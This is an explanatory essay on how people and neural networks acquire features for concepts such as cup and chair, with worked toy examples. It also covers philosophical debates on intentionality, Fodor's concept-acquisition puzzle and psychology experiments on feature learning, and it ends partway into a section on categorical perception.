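# How learning systems acquire the features behind concepts such as cup and chair, and whether those concepts are about anything

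## What is being asked about the concept of a cup?

Concept learning is the process by which a person, animal or machine comes to sort things into kinds and use that sorting. Psychologists study it in children and in volunteers who learn to sort unfamiliar shapes. Computer scientists study it in programs they train on photographs. Philosophers ask whether anything inside the person or machine is *about* those kinds after this learning.

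Suppose, for example, that a system receives pictures of cups, mugs, bowls, chairs and stools and must name each object correctly, with mugs counted as cups. The objects vary in shape and are shown from many angles, and some are upside down or partly hidden. Something inside the system has to stay roughly the same across all the cup pictures and differ for the bowl pictures. The question is what that something is and how it gets there.

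### Features, categories and concepts

The category is the kind itself, the cups out in the world. A concept is a lasting ability to sort things into that kind and to use the sorting in further thought or action. *L'apprentissage de concepts chez l'enfant* (2023), a French text on how children learn concepts, defines a concept as the mental representation of a category, and lists inference, explanation, communication and combination with other concepts among its functions. Someone who has the concept of a cup expects a cup to hold tea, looks for one when thirsty, and can make sense of "a cup with no bottom" the first time they hear it. A machine that only prints "cup" at the right moments has, at most, the ability to sort.

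A feature is a property that a system detects and uses to tell things apart, such as a handle or a backrest. People also use the word for the internal state that detects the property. In *The development of features in object concepts*, the psychologists Schyns, Goldstone and Thibaut (1998) say that the function of features is to mark what the members of one category have in common and to set them apart from other categories. A feature can do this without anyone being aware of it, and a system can detect it in different ways. For example, a system could detect squareness through four line segments, four corners, two smaller rectangles or a patch of pixels.

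A toy case shows why features are useful even though the picture already contains all the information the system will get. Each picture is a grid ten pixels wide and six high, and each object is a solid dark rectangle standing on the bottom edge. The cup is three pixels wide and four tall, and the bowl is six wide and two tall. Two pictures show the cup, first at the left edge and then six columns further right. Two more show the bowl, first at the left edge and then at the right edge.

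| Picture | Dark pixels | Pixels that differ from the first picture | Height | Width | Height ÷ width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup at the left | 12 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 1.33 |
| Same cup, further right | 12 | 24 | 4 | 3 | 1.33 |
| Bowl at the left | 12 | 12 | 2 | 6 | 0.33 |
| Same bowl, at the right | 12 | 24 | 2 | 6 | 0.33 |

Pixel by pixel, the first cup resembles the bowl at the left more than it resembles the same cup after it is moved. Weighting the pixels does not reliably fix this. Counting only the dark pixels in the third and fourth rows from the bottom gives both cups a score of 6 and both bowls a score of 0, but the bowl scores 12 when it is moved up two rows.

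No other set of weights fixes this. If each shape appears at all sixty positions on the grid, wrapping around at the edges, then any given pixel is dark in exactly 12 of the sixty pictures of each shape. The cups and bowls therefore have the same average score whatever the weights, so no threshold can have every cup above it and every bowl below it.

An object's height and width do not change when it moves. They span a small feature space, meaning the set of features available to a system, in which each object is a point. Both cup pictures are at (4, 3) and both bowl pictures are at (2, 6), so the rule "height ÷ width greater than 1" separates cups from bowls wherever they stand. Real cups and bowls are harder to sort because espresso cups can be squat and some bowls have handles. Telling a chair from a stool requires a feature unrelated to height or width.

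Anyone can work out height and width from the pixels, so the pixels contain that information, but not in a convenient format. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review of what neuroscientists, computer scientists and philosophers mean by "representation", describes the eye in the same terms. Signals leaving the retina carry information about which object is in view, but later stages of the brain have to reformat it before it becomes easy to read out. A common test of "easy" in that literature is whether a weighted sum can extract the information, and the pixels failed that test above. The review also distinguishes a usable format from actual use. An internal state might track handles in a readable way but have no effect on anything the system does, in which case it would not be one of the system's features in the sense defined here.

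### How a neural network gets its features

In the toy case a person chose height and width. An artificial neural network has to arrive at its features through training. It consists of simple units in layers, with a numerical weight on each connection between them. Millière (2024), in *Philosophy of Cognitive Science in the Age of Deep Learning*, gives the standard layout: an input layer receives the data, an output layer produces the response, and one or more hidden layers in between learn to represent features. For a picture, each input is the brightness of one pixel. A hidden unit multiplies each number it receives by the weight on that connection, adds up the products together with a constant, and passes the total through a fixed function *f*:

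h = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

A popular choice of *f* leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Without this bend at zero, any stack of layers would reduce to a single weighted sum of the pixels, which cannot sort even the rectangles in the table once their positions vary freely.

The weights usually start as small random numbers, so the first answers are worthless. Training then needs two things from outside, a supply of pictures with the right names attached and a loss, which is a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from those names. Gradient descent is the procedure that lowers the loss. For every weight it calculates how much the loss would change if that weight rose slightly, and then moves the weight a small step in the direction that brings the loss down:

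w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here L is the loss and η is the step size. Suppose a system has a single weight of 0.1, the input is 2, the correct output is 1, and the loss is the squared error. The output is 0.2 and the loss is 0.64. The slope of the loss with respect to the weight is 2 × (0.2 − 1) × 2 = −3.2, so a step size of 0.05 raises the weight to 0.26. The output becomes 0.52, and the loss drops to about 0.23. Training repeatedly adjusts all the weights at once in this way. The computer scientist LeCun (2016), lecturing at the Collège de France, compared the weights to knobs and said that large systems of that time had hundreds of millions of them, with millions of training samples in thousands of categories.

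In this procedure, the trainer supplies only the name "cup" and never mentions handles. If a hidden unit comes to respond to handles, it does so because that response helped lower the loss. A unit that responded to saucers, or to the kitchen tables where people tend to photograph cups, might have lowered it just as well.

### Aboutness and error

Suppose that after training, a unit deep in the network becomes active for cups and hardly anything else. Whether this unit is literally the network's idea of a cup depends on whether it has what philosophers call intentionality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* defines this as the capacity of a mind or mental state to be about or represent something, whether an object, a property or a situation. The term is not limited to intentions, so the belief that a cup is chipped has intentionality, as does a plan to buy a cup.

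Speaks (2007), in *Intentionality*, explains the term through otherwise dissimilar examples: a person's name, the needle of a car's fuel gauge, a belief about the weather in South Bend, Indiana, and the lines on a map of that town. Something can have intentionality even when its object does not exist, as with "Zeus", which purports to name someone but names nobody.

A state's intentional content is what the state is about, in a sense that allows the state to be wrong. The possibility of error distinguishes this from the sense in which smoke means fire. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, following the philosopher Paul Grice, smoke means fire only in that there is no smoke without fire. Smoke therefore cannot be mistaken, but people can say the word "fire" when nothing is burning. In *Experience as Representation*, the philosopher Fred Dretske gives the example of a broken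 speedometer that misrepresents the car's speed by reading 100 mph when nothing is moving that fast.

Carrying information is not enough for a state to have content. Baker and colleagues imagine two people, one of whom wears prism glasses that flip the image entering the eyes. Both visual systems carry the same amount of information about where things are, but only the wearer reaches to the left for a cup on the right. Calling this a misrepresentation requires more than a measure of information.

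A state also does not have to resemble what it is about. Dretske points out that a story can be in a book, and dragons can be in the story, without any dragons being in the book. Similarly, a brain or network can represent cups without containing anything cup-shaped.

Some things, such as thermometers, are about other things only because people treat them that way. The mercury rises with the temperature whether or not anyone looks, but its readings also correlate with other things. The philosopher Ronald McIntyre notes in *Naturalizing Phenomenology?* that a long run of readings below freezing may indicate that sweater sales will rise. The thermometer represents temperature rather than sweater sales because people built it to indicate temperature, so if the column sticks, the error is only about temperature. The thermometer's aboutness is derived, meaning that it comes from the people who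 make, use or interpret the thermometer.

A map's meaning is even more clearly borrowed. The blue stripe on Speaks's map stands for the St. Joseph River because of how people draw and read maps, and under a different legend it could stand for a bus route. Beliefs seem to be different. When someone believes that the cup is in the cupboard, nobody has assigned a meaning to the state of that person's brain, yet the belief is about the cup. Philosophers call this original intentionality, aboutness that a state has in its own right. On a widely held view, words and maps get their aboutness from states that have original intentionality.

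According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Daniel Dennett rejects any sharp line between original and derived intentionality because he holds that original intentionality is itself a product of natural selection. The distinction still helps locate the disagreement about machines. Engineers chose the name "cup" for one of the network's outputs, so that output has at least derived content, and the disagreement is over whether it also has original content.

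### Why good sorting does not settle what a state is about

The cup sorter raises two questions. The first is under what conditions a system acquires features that distinguish cups from bowls and chairs from stools. Experiments on learners, mathematical proofs and measurements of trained networks can answer it. The second is whether the resulting state is about cups and, if so, what makes it about cups. The same kinds of evidence may help answer this question, but only when combined with a theory of content, and philosophers have several. Everyday talk doesn't separate the two questions, since "the network has learned what a cup is" can mean either that the network scored well on a test or that it has thoughts about cups.

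Even if a system sorts cups perfectly, whether its concept is about anything remains an open question. In *Semantic engines*, the philosopher John Haugeland (1981) describes a solitaire game with pegs on a board of thirty-three holes, in which the player jumps one peg over another into an empty hole and removes the peg it jumped. He then describes a game in which the player moves lettered and numbered dominoes between two baskets, three at a time. The two games are the same, move for move. The rules depend only on which tokens are where, not on anything the tokens might mean. A program could therefore play flawlessly, and its rules alone would not determine whether it was playing with pegs or with dominoes.

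The same is true of the cup rule from the table. "First number ÷ second number greater than 1" sorts crockery when it is given heights and widths, and loan applicants when it is given incomes and debts. One could reply that a real cup sorter has a camera facing actual cups, and that this connection makes its states about cups. That may be right, but it is already an answer to the second question, and it relies on the connection to cups rather than on the accuracy score. The symbol grounding problem is the question of how a symbol could get its connection to the world from something other than more symbols or an outside interpreter.

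One might still feel that the machine's states mean nothing *to the machine*, whereas a person's thoughts mean something to the person. Dretske once held that people respond to a symbol's meaning, while machines and animals respond only to the symbol itself. Ansgar Beckermann, in *Bedeutungsverstehen als Kennzeichen des Mentalen*, objects that having a meaning is not one of a symbol's causal powers, even in the human case. If he is right, anyone who wants to distinguish the sorter from a person needs a reason other than that meanings play no causal role in its arithmetic.

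Poor sorting also leaves open whether a concept is about anything. Baker and colleagues consider an animal with an internal state that represents a predator nearby. Since fleeing needlessly does far less harm than missing a predator, the animal may be better off if the state is often false. If the state occurs a hundred times and a predator is present for only five of them, it is a very unreliable predator detector. Yet calling the other ninety-five occurrences false alarms assumes that the state is about predators. If it were about rustling in the grass, all hundred might be correct. Similarly, when a person in a dim kitchen mistakes a sugar bowl for a cup, their belief is false because it is the belief that the thing is a cup.

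We cannot count a system's errors until we settle what its states are supposed to be about. When an engineer reports that a network names 98 per cent of cups correctly, "correctly" means that the names match labels supplied by the engineer or someone else. The figure measures how well the network meets that standard, but not whether the network has a standard of its own.

The two questions may still be related. Speaks's list of theories of content includes one of Dretske's, on which a state is about whatever it varied with during the learning period. On that theory, the training history of the cup unit would be direct evidence of its content. A philosopher who rejects the theory can accept every detail of that history and still deny that the unit is about cups.

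## Why not choose the right features in advance?

In the toy case of the cup and the bowl, a person looked at the shapes and picked height and width as the features. Many theories of recognition work the same way on a larger scale. The theorist first lists the features and then asks how people or machines weight and combine them. In such a theory, learning can only select from the features already on the list.

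### Catalogues of parts

The best-known catalogue of features for objects comes from the psychologist Irving Biederman, whose 1987 theory describes objects as combinations of 36 simple solids, such as cylinders, cones and blocks. A cup is a cylinder with a curved tube on its side, and moving the tube to the top makes it a bucket. The 36 solids form 666 different pairs (a pair may use the same solid twice), without counting the different ways of joining them. The solids also look distinct from most angles, which helps to explain why a telephone remains recognisable when someone turns it round.

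Other fields had catalogues too. In 1972 the computer scientist Roger Schank proposed about 20 basic units for the meanings of sentences. The meaning of "Anna drank her tea" contains the unit INGEST, and the meaning of "Anna took her cup to the kitchen" contains PTRANS, short for physical transfer. Fisher's 1986 model of letter recognition identifies a capital A by two diagonal bars and a horizontal one.

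Engineers in computer vision made many of their features by hand. A popular method, SIFT, picks out distinctive points in a photograph and describes the patch around each point by the directions in which the brightness changes. A learning program then only had to weight these descriptions. Hand-made features were common until 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a network that learned its features from the pixels and named the objects in photographs more accurately than systems that used hand-made features.

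Psychologists also tended to choose the features in advance. In a classic experiment, volunteers see simple shapes and have to discover a rule such as "white and square". Schyns and colleagues point out that whiteness and squareness are already obvious to the volunteers, who only have to work out the rule. A child learning about dogs and tables also has to find the features.

In *Précis of The Origin of Concepts*, the developmental psychologist Susan Carey makes a similar complaint about research on categories. People list flying, laying eggs and nesting in trees as features of birds, and these features do predict which birds people consider typical. But the idea of laying eggs is no simpler than the idea of a bird, so a baby is unlikely to start out with it.

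### Too coarse or too fine

Schyns and colleagues argue that any fixed list of features runs into one of two problems. If the features are large and meaningful, like solids or bars, they suit the kinds the theorist had in mind but fail on others. Diagonal and horizontal bars, for example, describe letters well but ellipses badly. Adding curves to the list would help with ellipses, but the next unforeseen kind would require another addition. Biederman's solids share this weakness. They cannot distinguish between many similar kinds, and members of the same kind can be made of different solids. A dining chair, for instance, stands on four legs, while an office chair stands on a column with castors.

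Tiny features such as pixels can describe any picture, but individually they don't reveal the regularities that matter. For example, a picture made of two pixels side by side, each light or dark, is symmetrical when the pixels match. Knowing that the left pixel is dark doesn't help you tell whether they match.

This case has the same form as XOR ("exclusive or"), the standard example that Schyns and colleagues use to show how useful a new feature can be.

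| Left | Right | Symmetrical? | Added feature: do they match? | Another feature: are both dark? | Left + right − 2 × "both dark" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | yes | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | no | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | no | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | yes | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A linear rule compares a weighted sum of the pixels with a threshold *t*. Suppose we want only the asymmetrical pictures to score above *t*. The blank picture scores 0, so *t* must be at least 0. The two asymmetrical pictures score w₁ and w₂, so each weight must be greater than *t*. But then the all-dark picture scores w₁ + w₂, which is more than 2*t* and so above *t*, even though the picture is symmetrical. A rule that scores only the symmetrical pictures above *t* fails for the same reason, with the inequalities reversed.

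Schyns and colleagues add a third input, which is 1 when the pixels match and 0 when they differ. A rule that uses this input alone sorts all four pictures, but only because the input is already the answer. A feature that is not itself the answer also works. If the third input is 1 only when both pixels are dark, the sum in the last column separates the pictures. A hidden unit of the kind described earlier can compute this feature with two weights of 1 and a constant of −1. Adding one feature makes it easy for a linear rule to sort pictures it could not sort from the pixels alone, so most of the difficulty lies in finding that feature.

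Schyns and colleagues doubt that perception proposes a list of candidate features from which the task then picks the useful ones, because the list would be so long. They say an outline with 20 bumps has 380 possible parsings even if each part has to be a single unbroken stretch. This matches a count in which a stretch can start at any of the 20 bumps and include between 1 and 19 of them (20 × 19 = 380). If a part could include bumps scattered around the outline, there would be over a million. Schyns and colleagues conclude that the categories someone is learning must guide the search for features from the start. The number alone doesn't prove this, since a computer can check 380 candidates in an instant, but every new outline adds another 380 candidates and most real objects vary in more than their bumps.

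A system can have built-in help in finding features without starting with the features themselves. Hoffman and Richards proposed in 1984 that people divide a shape into parts at the deepest points of its dents. This rule specifies where to cut but not what the parts will look like, so it can produce a part that no one listed in advance.

Schyns and colleagues want theorists to explain how features arise instead of stipulating them. A theorist explaining letter recognition looks at letters and comes up with bars. Someone learning to tell letters apart has to do much the same thing, and a theory that starts with the bars leaves that step unexplained. Evidence that people use particular features also doesn't show that they had those features before learning. Biederman found that people had special trouble with line drawings when the segments he erased made the solids unrecoverable. This suggests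 that people use something like his solids, but adults who have spent decades among boxes and pots could have learned them.

The argument against pixels has held up less well, because networks now routinely learn from them. Schyns and colleagues granted that a system could in principle extract useful features from pixels, but they thought it impractical because the number of possible pictures grows so quickly with the number of pixels. Even the toy grid of sixty pixels allows more than 10¹⁸ patterns of light and dark. The networks that learn from pixels do so by building other features and sorting by those, as Schyns and colleagues said a successful learner would have to do.

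### Fodor's argument that nobody learns a basic concept

All of this assumes that a learner can end up with something it did not have before. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued from 1975 onwards that, in the case of concepts, this is impossible. *Solutions to Fodor's Puzzle of Concept Acquisition* (Niyogi and Snedeker, 2005), the transcript of a symposium, contains his own short statement of the argument. The original version has three steps:

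1. Learning a concept means forming a hypothesis about it and testing that hypothesis.
2. Nobody can learn a basic concept in this way, because the hypothesis would have to contain the concept. (A basic concept is one that does not consist of other concepts.)
3. Most everyday concepts are basic.

It follows that nobody learns most everyday concepts.

A volunteer can learn that "dax" means "small or red" because she already has the concepts SMALL, RED and OR. A child could assemble the concept CUP from its parts in the same way if a cup were by definition a small open vessel with a handle. But some cups have no handle, and some small open vessels with handles are jugs. Fodor reviewed the attempts to define ordinary words and concluded that nearly all had failed. Without a definition, the only correct hypothesis left is that cups are the things that are cups, and a child must already have the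 concept CUP to think of it. Carey (2014) sets out a restatement of the argument by the philosopher Georges Rey, which applies the third step only to words with a single meaningful part, so it covers "cup" but not "teacup".

Most critics attacked the third step, and by 2005 Fodor had decided he didn't need it. He said that if you can think about being a bachelor, you have the concept BACHELOR. Testing the hypothesis that bachelors are unmarried men requires thinking about being an unmarried man, which is the same as being a bachelor. So you have the concept before the test begins, even though it has a definition.

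Fodor allowed that some concepts might be absent at birth and come from experience without being learned, much as a duckling imprints on its mother. *The End of Radical Concept Nativism* (Rule and Piantadosi, 2025) describes his later version, in which a person first learns a stereotype, a statistical impression of what cups tend to be like. The brain then "locks" onto the property of being a cup through a purely neurological process that involves no reasoning. Fodor had doubts about where this led, and wrote at the end of his 1981 paper, "I am not convinced myself."

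The argument applies to neural networks too. Rule and Piantadosi explain that a network's layout determines in advance which weight settings are possible, and that training only moves the network from one setting to another. By contrast, the philosopher Daniel Rothschild (2026) stresses in *The New Associationism* that today's networks start with virtually no information about their tasks, and that nobody has to spell out a set of hypotheses for them.

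Both descriptions are correct, but only the second concerns what the network can do before training. An untrained network has no unit that reliably detects handles, so it lacks that feature, even though some setting of its weights would detect them. The psychologist Alison Gopnik made a related point at the symposium. A collaborator had told her that anyone who puts any limit on what people can learn is already a nativist and differs from other nativists only in degree. She replied that this is a much weaker sense of "innate" than Fodor's.

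So Fodor's argument does not rule out feature creation. It is a more serious objection to the claim that a system with new features thereby has a new *concept*. Fodor thought psychologists had confused the two by treating having a concept as a sorting skill. On his view, people sort cups by thinking about which things are cups, so they must be able to think about cups before they can sort them.

### Getting a concept without already having it

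Some replies accept that learners test hypotheses but deny that this is circular. The philosopher Michael Deigan (2023) observes in *Don't trust Fodor's guide in Monte Carlo* that doing something once by luck does not show an ability to do it. Someone who spins a combination lock at random may open it without being able to open it at will. Likewise, a learner who generates hypotheses at random may happen on the right one about cups without being able to think about cups at will. The learner gains that ability afterwards, if the hypothesis fits the examples and the learner stores it. Rule and Piantadosi note that this reply only works for learners that rely on chance.

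Rule and Piantadosi's own reply is based on the limits of memory. A mind that can combine at most five symbols at a time cannot form a concept that takes six. But if it first packs three of the symbols into one named unit and the other three into another, it can form the concept by combining the two units. Rule and Piantadosi concede that a mind able to run any program could already express every computable concept, given unlimited memory and time. No one has either, so we can infer little from this about which thoughts a particular child can have.

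Others reject the first step. The psychologist Jean Mandler argued at the symposium that babies cannot begin by testing hypotheses, because they have no concepts in which to state one. She proposed that they redescribe what they see in terms of about 16 innate spatial notions, such as "into a container" and "start of a path". On her account, the concept CONTAINER comes before CUP, so a seven-month-old who sees a cup thinks of it as a container. This avoids hypothesis testing but still assumes a basic vocabulary. Jesse Snedeker, who moderated the discussion, said that most of the proposed solutions had their own primitives and built everything else from them.

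Carey tries to explain how children go beyond the concepts they start with. She holds that babies begin with representations of objects, agents and number, and she knows of no way to construct these from colours and shapes. She argues that later concepts come from a process she calls Quinian bootstrapping, after the philosopher W. V. Quine. Her main example is counting. A child first learns to recite "one, two, three, four" without knowing what the words mean. Separately, the child can represent small sets of objects. The child then connects the first few words with sets of the right size and notices that the next word in the list goes with one more thing in the set. Extending this pattern gives "seven" a meaning, although the child had no exact representation of seven things.

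Rey replies that the child could not have formed the generalisation unless it had been able to express "seven" all along. He grants that bootstrapping changes which concepts the child can actually use, but denies that it changes which ones the child's mind could in principle express. An account of learning that explained the first change would already explain a great deal. However, Carey says that bootstrapping needs external symbols such as words, so it cannot explain how a baby without language comes to tell cups from bowls.

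She has a simpler example that doesn't involve language. Young indigo buntings learn to navigate by watching the night sky, and birds raised under a false sky in a planetarium can stay permanently disoriented. Here learning adds something new to the bird's mind. Rule and Piantadosi caution that the bird may be born with a mental placeholder for the north star and only have to learn where that star is.

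The philosophers Eric Margolis and Stephen Laurence start from Fodor's own theory of content, on which a concept is about dogs because dogs reliably cause it to occur in the mind. If so, acquiring DOG means acquiring that causal link, and nobody has to state what a dog is. In Rule and Piantadosi's summary of their account, a child meets an animal with an unfamiliar overall shape and, because children tend to group things by shape, forms a new mental symbol for things like it. Children also tend to assume that members of a natural kind share some hidden nature, which helps correct the grouping when looks mislead. In time, dogs and little else trigger the symbol.

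Of the replies so far, this one is closest to what happens in a trained network, where a hidden unit can also come to respond to a kind without anyone stating what the kind is. Margolis and Laurence offer it as a sketch and consider the problem open. It suits dogs better than cups, which have no hidden nature as animals do, and it relies on a causal theory of content that many philosophers reject. In *Learning Matters*, Margolis and Laurence argue more generally that Fodor never showed concept learning to be impossible and that there are many promising models of it.

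New concepts can also start from descriptions. Rule and Piantadosi report an example from the philosopher Daniel Weiskopf, in which someone can think of a sandwich only as "the thing I had for lunch". The person then introduces a new symbol for that kind of thing, which will still stand for sandwiches even if tomorrow's lunch is pizza. The description picked out an example without containing the concept SANDWICH. In *The origins of concepts*, Weiskopf (2008) argues that such mechanisms count as learning because the learner has good reason to use them.

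### Chairs from every angle

These replies assume that the learner can see which things belong together. The philosopher Cameron Buckner addresses how it could do so in *Empiricism without Magic* (2018). John Locke wrote in 1690 that the general idea of a triangle must be neither equilateral nor scalene, "but all and none of these at once". George Berkeley ridiculed him because nobody can picture such a triangle. Chairs pose the same problem. A chair seen from the front looks little like the same chair seen from above, and the pixels of the front view may be more like those of a table. Engineers call differences in position, size and angle nuisance variation, because they change the picture without changing what is in it.

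Buckner's answer is "transformational abstraction", and his model for it is the deep convolutional network, a type of neural network designed for images. The network applies a small filter with the same weights at every position in the picture, then sets negative results to zero. A pooling unit passes on only the largest response from a group of neighbouring positions, which discards that response's exact position. The next layer applies its own filters to the result, and the process repeats through many layers.

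The cups and bowls from the earlier grid show why this helps. Suppose a filter covers four pixels in a vertical stack, gives each a weight of 1 and adds a constant of −3. Inside a cup, which is four pixels tall, the result is 4 − 3 = 1. A bowl is only two pixels tall, so the result is at most 2 − 3 = −1, which is then set to zero. If the filter wraps around the edges of the grid, as the shapes did, pooling over the whole grid gives 1 for every cup and 0 for every bowl, wherever they are. No weighting of the individual pixels could do this. A person chose this filter, but a network can find its filters through gradient descent.

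A change of viewpoint is harder to handle than a shift to the right, and it takes many layers. Early filters respond to edges at various angles, and later ones respond to combinations of the earlier filters' outputs. Buckner borrows an analogy from neuroscience in which all views of chairs form one sheet of paper, all views of tables form another, and the two are crumpled into a ball. Each layer unfolds the ball a little, until a straight cut can separate the sheets. The front and top views of a chair are then on the same side of the cut, although no single image looks like both. On this reading, Locke's general idea is a whole region of a feature space, and Berkeley was wrong to look for a mental picture.

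On this basis, Buckner defines abstraction as a matter of degree. One format is more abstract than another, for a given set of tasks, if it tolerates more of the nuisance variation in those tasks. He could also point to progress in recognising chairs. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks complained that no vision program could find arbitrary chairs in arbitrary images. By 2018 various networks labelled chairs with 50 to 70 per cent accuracy in a standard collection of photographs, where chairs were the hardest of the 20 kinds of object to label.

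Training such a network never requires a hypothesis that contains CHAIR. Its designers do fix the use of small filters, their reuse at every position, and the pooling in advance. Buckner describes these choices as a very strong built-in assumption that a feature's precise position does not matter to what kind of thing an object is. That assumption holds for chairs, cats and teapots alike, and it leaves the choice of features to training.

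Buckner also claims that networks can go from a general idea to an example, and some can generate images of chairs from new angles. *Imagination is a Powerful Deceiver*, a commentary on his later book, objects that this does not address a problem Fodor raised for David Hume's theory of the mind. Producing an image of a bell from the general idea of a bell does not explain how a history of hearing bells before meals makes the thought of a bell lead to the thought of food. The objection does not affect Buckner's 2018 claim about chairs, because that claim concerns how examples lead to a general category. He says he is not explaining concepts in the strict sense, which different people can share and which have objective standards of correctness.

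### Does abstraction from similarities go round in circles?

The philosopher Jesse Lopes (2023), in *Can Deep CNNs Avoid Infinite Regress/Circularity in Content Constitution?*, accepts Buckner's description of these networks but concludes that they cannot have concepts. He takes his argument from Edmund Husserl, who used it in the early twentieth century against theories like Locke's. A red triangle resembles a red square in colour and a green triangle in shape, and something has to determine the respect in which each pair is similar. According to Lopes, only further similarities can do this for the network, namely similarities to the red-like or triangle-like things it met in training. But those things were also similar in some respect, which has to be determined in turn, and so on without end. He concludes that the network never reaches *the same* shape or colour.

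A closely related objection is that theories that build identity out of similarity are circular. To say that two things are similar, one has to say in what respect, and that means naming something they have in common. Similarity therefore presupposes the identity it is supposed to explain.

For features, there is a good answer to the regress. The filter in the toy case adds four numbers and subtracts three, and the result is exactly 1 for every cup. The cups are alike in containing four dark pixels in a stack, and the filter's weights specify this respect without any further appeal to similarity. Earlier examples may have caused the weights to take these values, but the filter does not compare new cups with them. The circularity charge seems to me to similarly confuse describing a likeness with responding to it. We may need a concept of shape to say how two triangles are alike, but a mechanism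 can respond to their shape without describing it.

Lopes's worry about concepts is harder to dismiss. Suppose someone reasons that all cups are breakable and that this thing is a cup, so it is breakable. The inference works only if CUP has the same meaning in both premises, not just a similar one. At the symposium, Fodor pressed a related complaint that statistical clusters, unlike concepts, do not combine. Anyone with the concepts BROWN and COW can think of a brown cow, but he saw no general way to form that thought from a stereotype of a cow and a remembered example of something brown.

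Lopes sees three possible responses to the argument. Researchers can ignore it, as he thinks most do. They can accept it and give up the demand for identical meanings, on the grounds that networks recognise things very well without them. Or they can accept both the argument and the demand, as he recommends. He proposes a mind with two systems, a network and an inner language with its own grammar. The network learns what cups tend to look like and, once it comes close enough, triggers a separate symbol for CUP in the inner language. This triggering step is the same as Fodor's locking, and Margolis and Laurence argue that Fodor's biological account of how concepts arise is unworkable.

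A network could meet part of the demand without a second system by using the same internal state for CUP in both premises, just as the filter gives the same output for every cup. But using the same state twice does not show that the state is about cups. The state could be about cup-shaped things both times, and the inference would be just as valid.

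## When do people acquire new features?

In the 1990s psychologists began to test whether learning a category can give adults a feature they did not have before. They taught volunteers to sort unfamiliar shapes, then checked whether the training had changed how the volunteers divided up the shapes or told them apart. The shapes had to be unfamiliar because someone who learns about a new kind of chair, for example, already knows about legs and seats.

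### Mugs first or glasses first

Rodet and Schyns (1994), in *Learning Features of Representation in Conceptual Context*, explain the idea with a Martian who has never seen anything from Earth. It first learns about glasses and stores their shape as a new feature, "cylinder". Mugs have a cylinder too, so when the Martian later learns about them, it adds the feature "handle" to tell them from glasses. If it had learned about mugs first, with nothing similar to compare them to, it could have stored the whole mug shape as a single feature. It would then have added "cylinder" when it met glasses, and would not have needed "handle". The Martian sorts mugs and glasses perfectly in both cases, but with different features.

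Schyns and colleagues distinguish two types of category learning. In fixed-space learning, the learner's existing features can express the new category, and the learner only has to find the right weights or combination. In flexible-space learning, the existing features can't express the category, so the learner has to add a feature.

The toy case of heights and widths shows the difference. Suppose a mug and a glass are both four units tall and three wide, ignoring the handle. Both are at the point (4, 3), so no rule about height and width can give them different names. If the learner adds a feature that is 1 for things with a handle and 0 for things without, the mug moves to (4, 3, 1) and the glass to (4, 3, 0), and a simple rule can separate them.

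### Finding the parts of unfamiliar shapes

Schyns and Murphy (1991), in *The Ontogeny of Units in Object Categories*, taught twelve students to recognise "Martian rocks", lumpy spheres drawn by a computer. Each rock had eight regions around its equator. In each category, one region had the same shape on every rock and the other seven varied at random. Half the students learned a category whose constant part was *a*, and the other half learned one whose constant part was *b*.

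Before learning, the students outlined the parts of a rock that they thought were important. They outlined 44 parts in all, and only one covered at least half of the region that defined the category. The students then studied rocks from their category until they could pick out its members without a mistake. By the end, their outlines covered on average 93 per cent of the part that defined their own category, but only 8 per cent of the part that defined the other group's category. They also outlined fewer irrelevant parts, an average of 0.21 per rock, down from 2.78.

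This could just mean that the students had learned which parts to report, but the second half of the experiment is harder to explain that way. The twelve students learned a new category, in which *a* and *b* were always side by side, and six newcomers learned it too. The experienced students all outlined *a* and *b* as two parts, while the newcomers all outlined them together as one.

Comparing the members of a category can also reveal parts. In *The Abstraction of Relevant Features by Children and Adults*, Thibaut asked adults and four-year-olds to circle the important parts of an unfamiliar outline. Some saw it alone, and others saw it with five distorted versions in which the same parts were longer, shorter or broader. Four of the parts were small. No more than one of the adults who saw the outline alone circled any given small part, while 9 to 11 of the 20 adults who saw all six shapes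 circled each one. The children gained much less from the comparison and were less consistent. Some divided a region one way in five of the shapes and another way in the sixth.

In *Categorization and the Parsing of Objects*, Pevtzow and Goldstone (1994) measured reaction times instead of asking for outlines. Their 45 students learned to sort figures made of straight lines. One group learned to put figures 1 and 2 in one category and figures 3 and 4 in another, while the other group learned to put 1 with 3 and 2 with 4. The two groupings made different sets of three connected lines useful for sorting. The students then saw a whole figure, followed a second later by a smaller piece beside it, and had to say whether the figure contained the piece.

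Students were quicker to confirm that a piece was present if it had been useful in their own training. The pieces useful to one group were useless to the other, so the shapes of the pieces cannot explain the difference. However, some of the difference may come from a habit of answering "present" for useful pieces. Students were faster to say "present" than "absent" when asked about a useful piece, and faster to say "absent" than "present" when asked about a useless one.

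### The same categories in a different order

Rodet and Schyns tested the Martian story on 20 students in Grenoble, using "Martian cells", which were grey discs with dark blobs inside. Every cell in category X contained a blob *x*, and every cell in category XY contained *x* joined to another blob, *y*. Half the students learned X first and half learned XY first. The two groups then did about equally well at naming new cells. But when a cell contained *x* and *y* apart, the X-first group tended to call it XY, and the XY-first group tended to call it X.

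The XY-first group may never have picked out *y*, since they did not need it to sort the cells. When Rodet and Schyns later asked them to circle the parts they had seen, most ignored *y*. *Categorization creates functional features* (Schyns and Rodet, 1997) dealt with this problem by adding a third category, Y, whose members contained *y* without *x*. The table shows how the two groups classified the test cells.

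| Order of learning | Only *x* | Only *y* | *x* joined to *y* | *x* and *y* apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, then Y, then XY | X | Y | XY | XY |
| XY, then X, then Y | X | Y | XY | X or Y |

Both groups could recognise *x* and *y* separately, so neither had overlooked a blob. But only the group that had learned X and Y first treated the separated blobs as an XY cell. Schyns and Rodet conclude that this group saw XY as a combination of two features, while the other group had a third feature, *xy*, for the joined shape. Their neural network simulations supported this interpretation.

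### Sharper discrimination at the boundary

Learning categories can also change how well people tell things apart along a dimension they already know. In *Influences of categorization on perceptual discrimination*, Goldstone (1994) trained volunteers to sort squares by size or brightness, then asked them to judge whether the two squares in a pair were the same or different.

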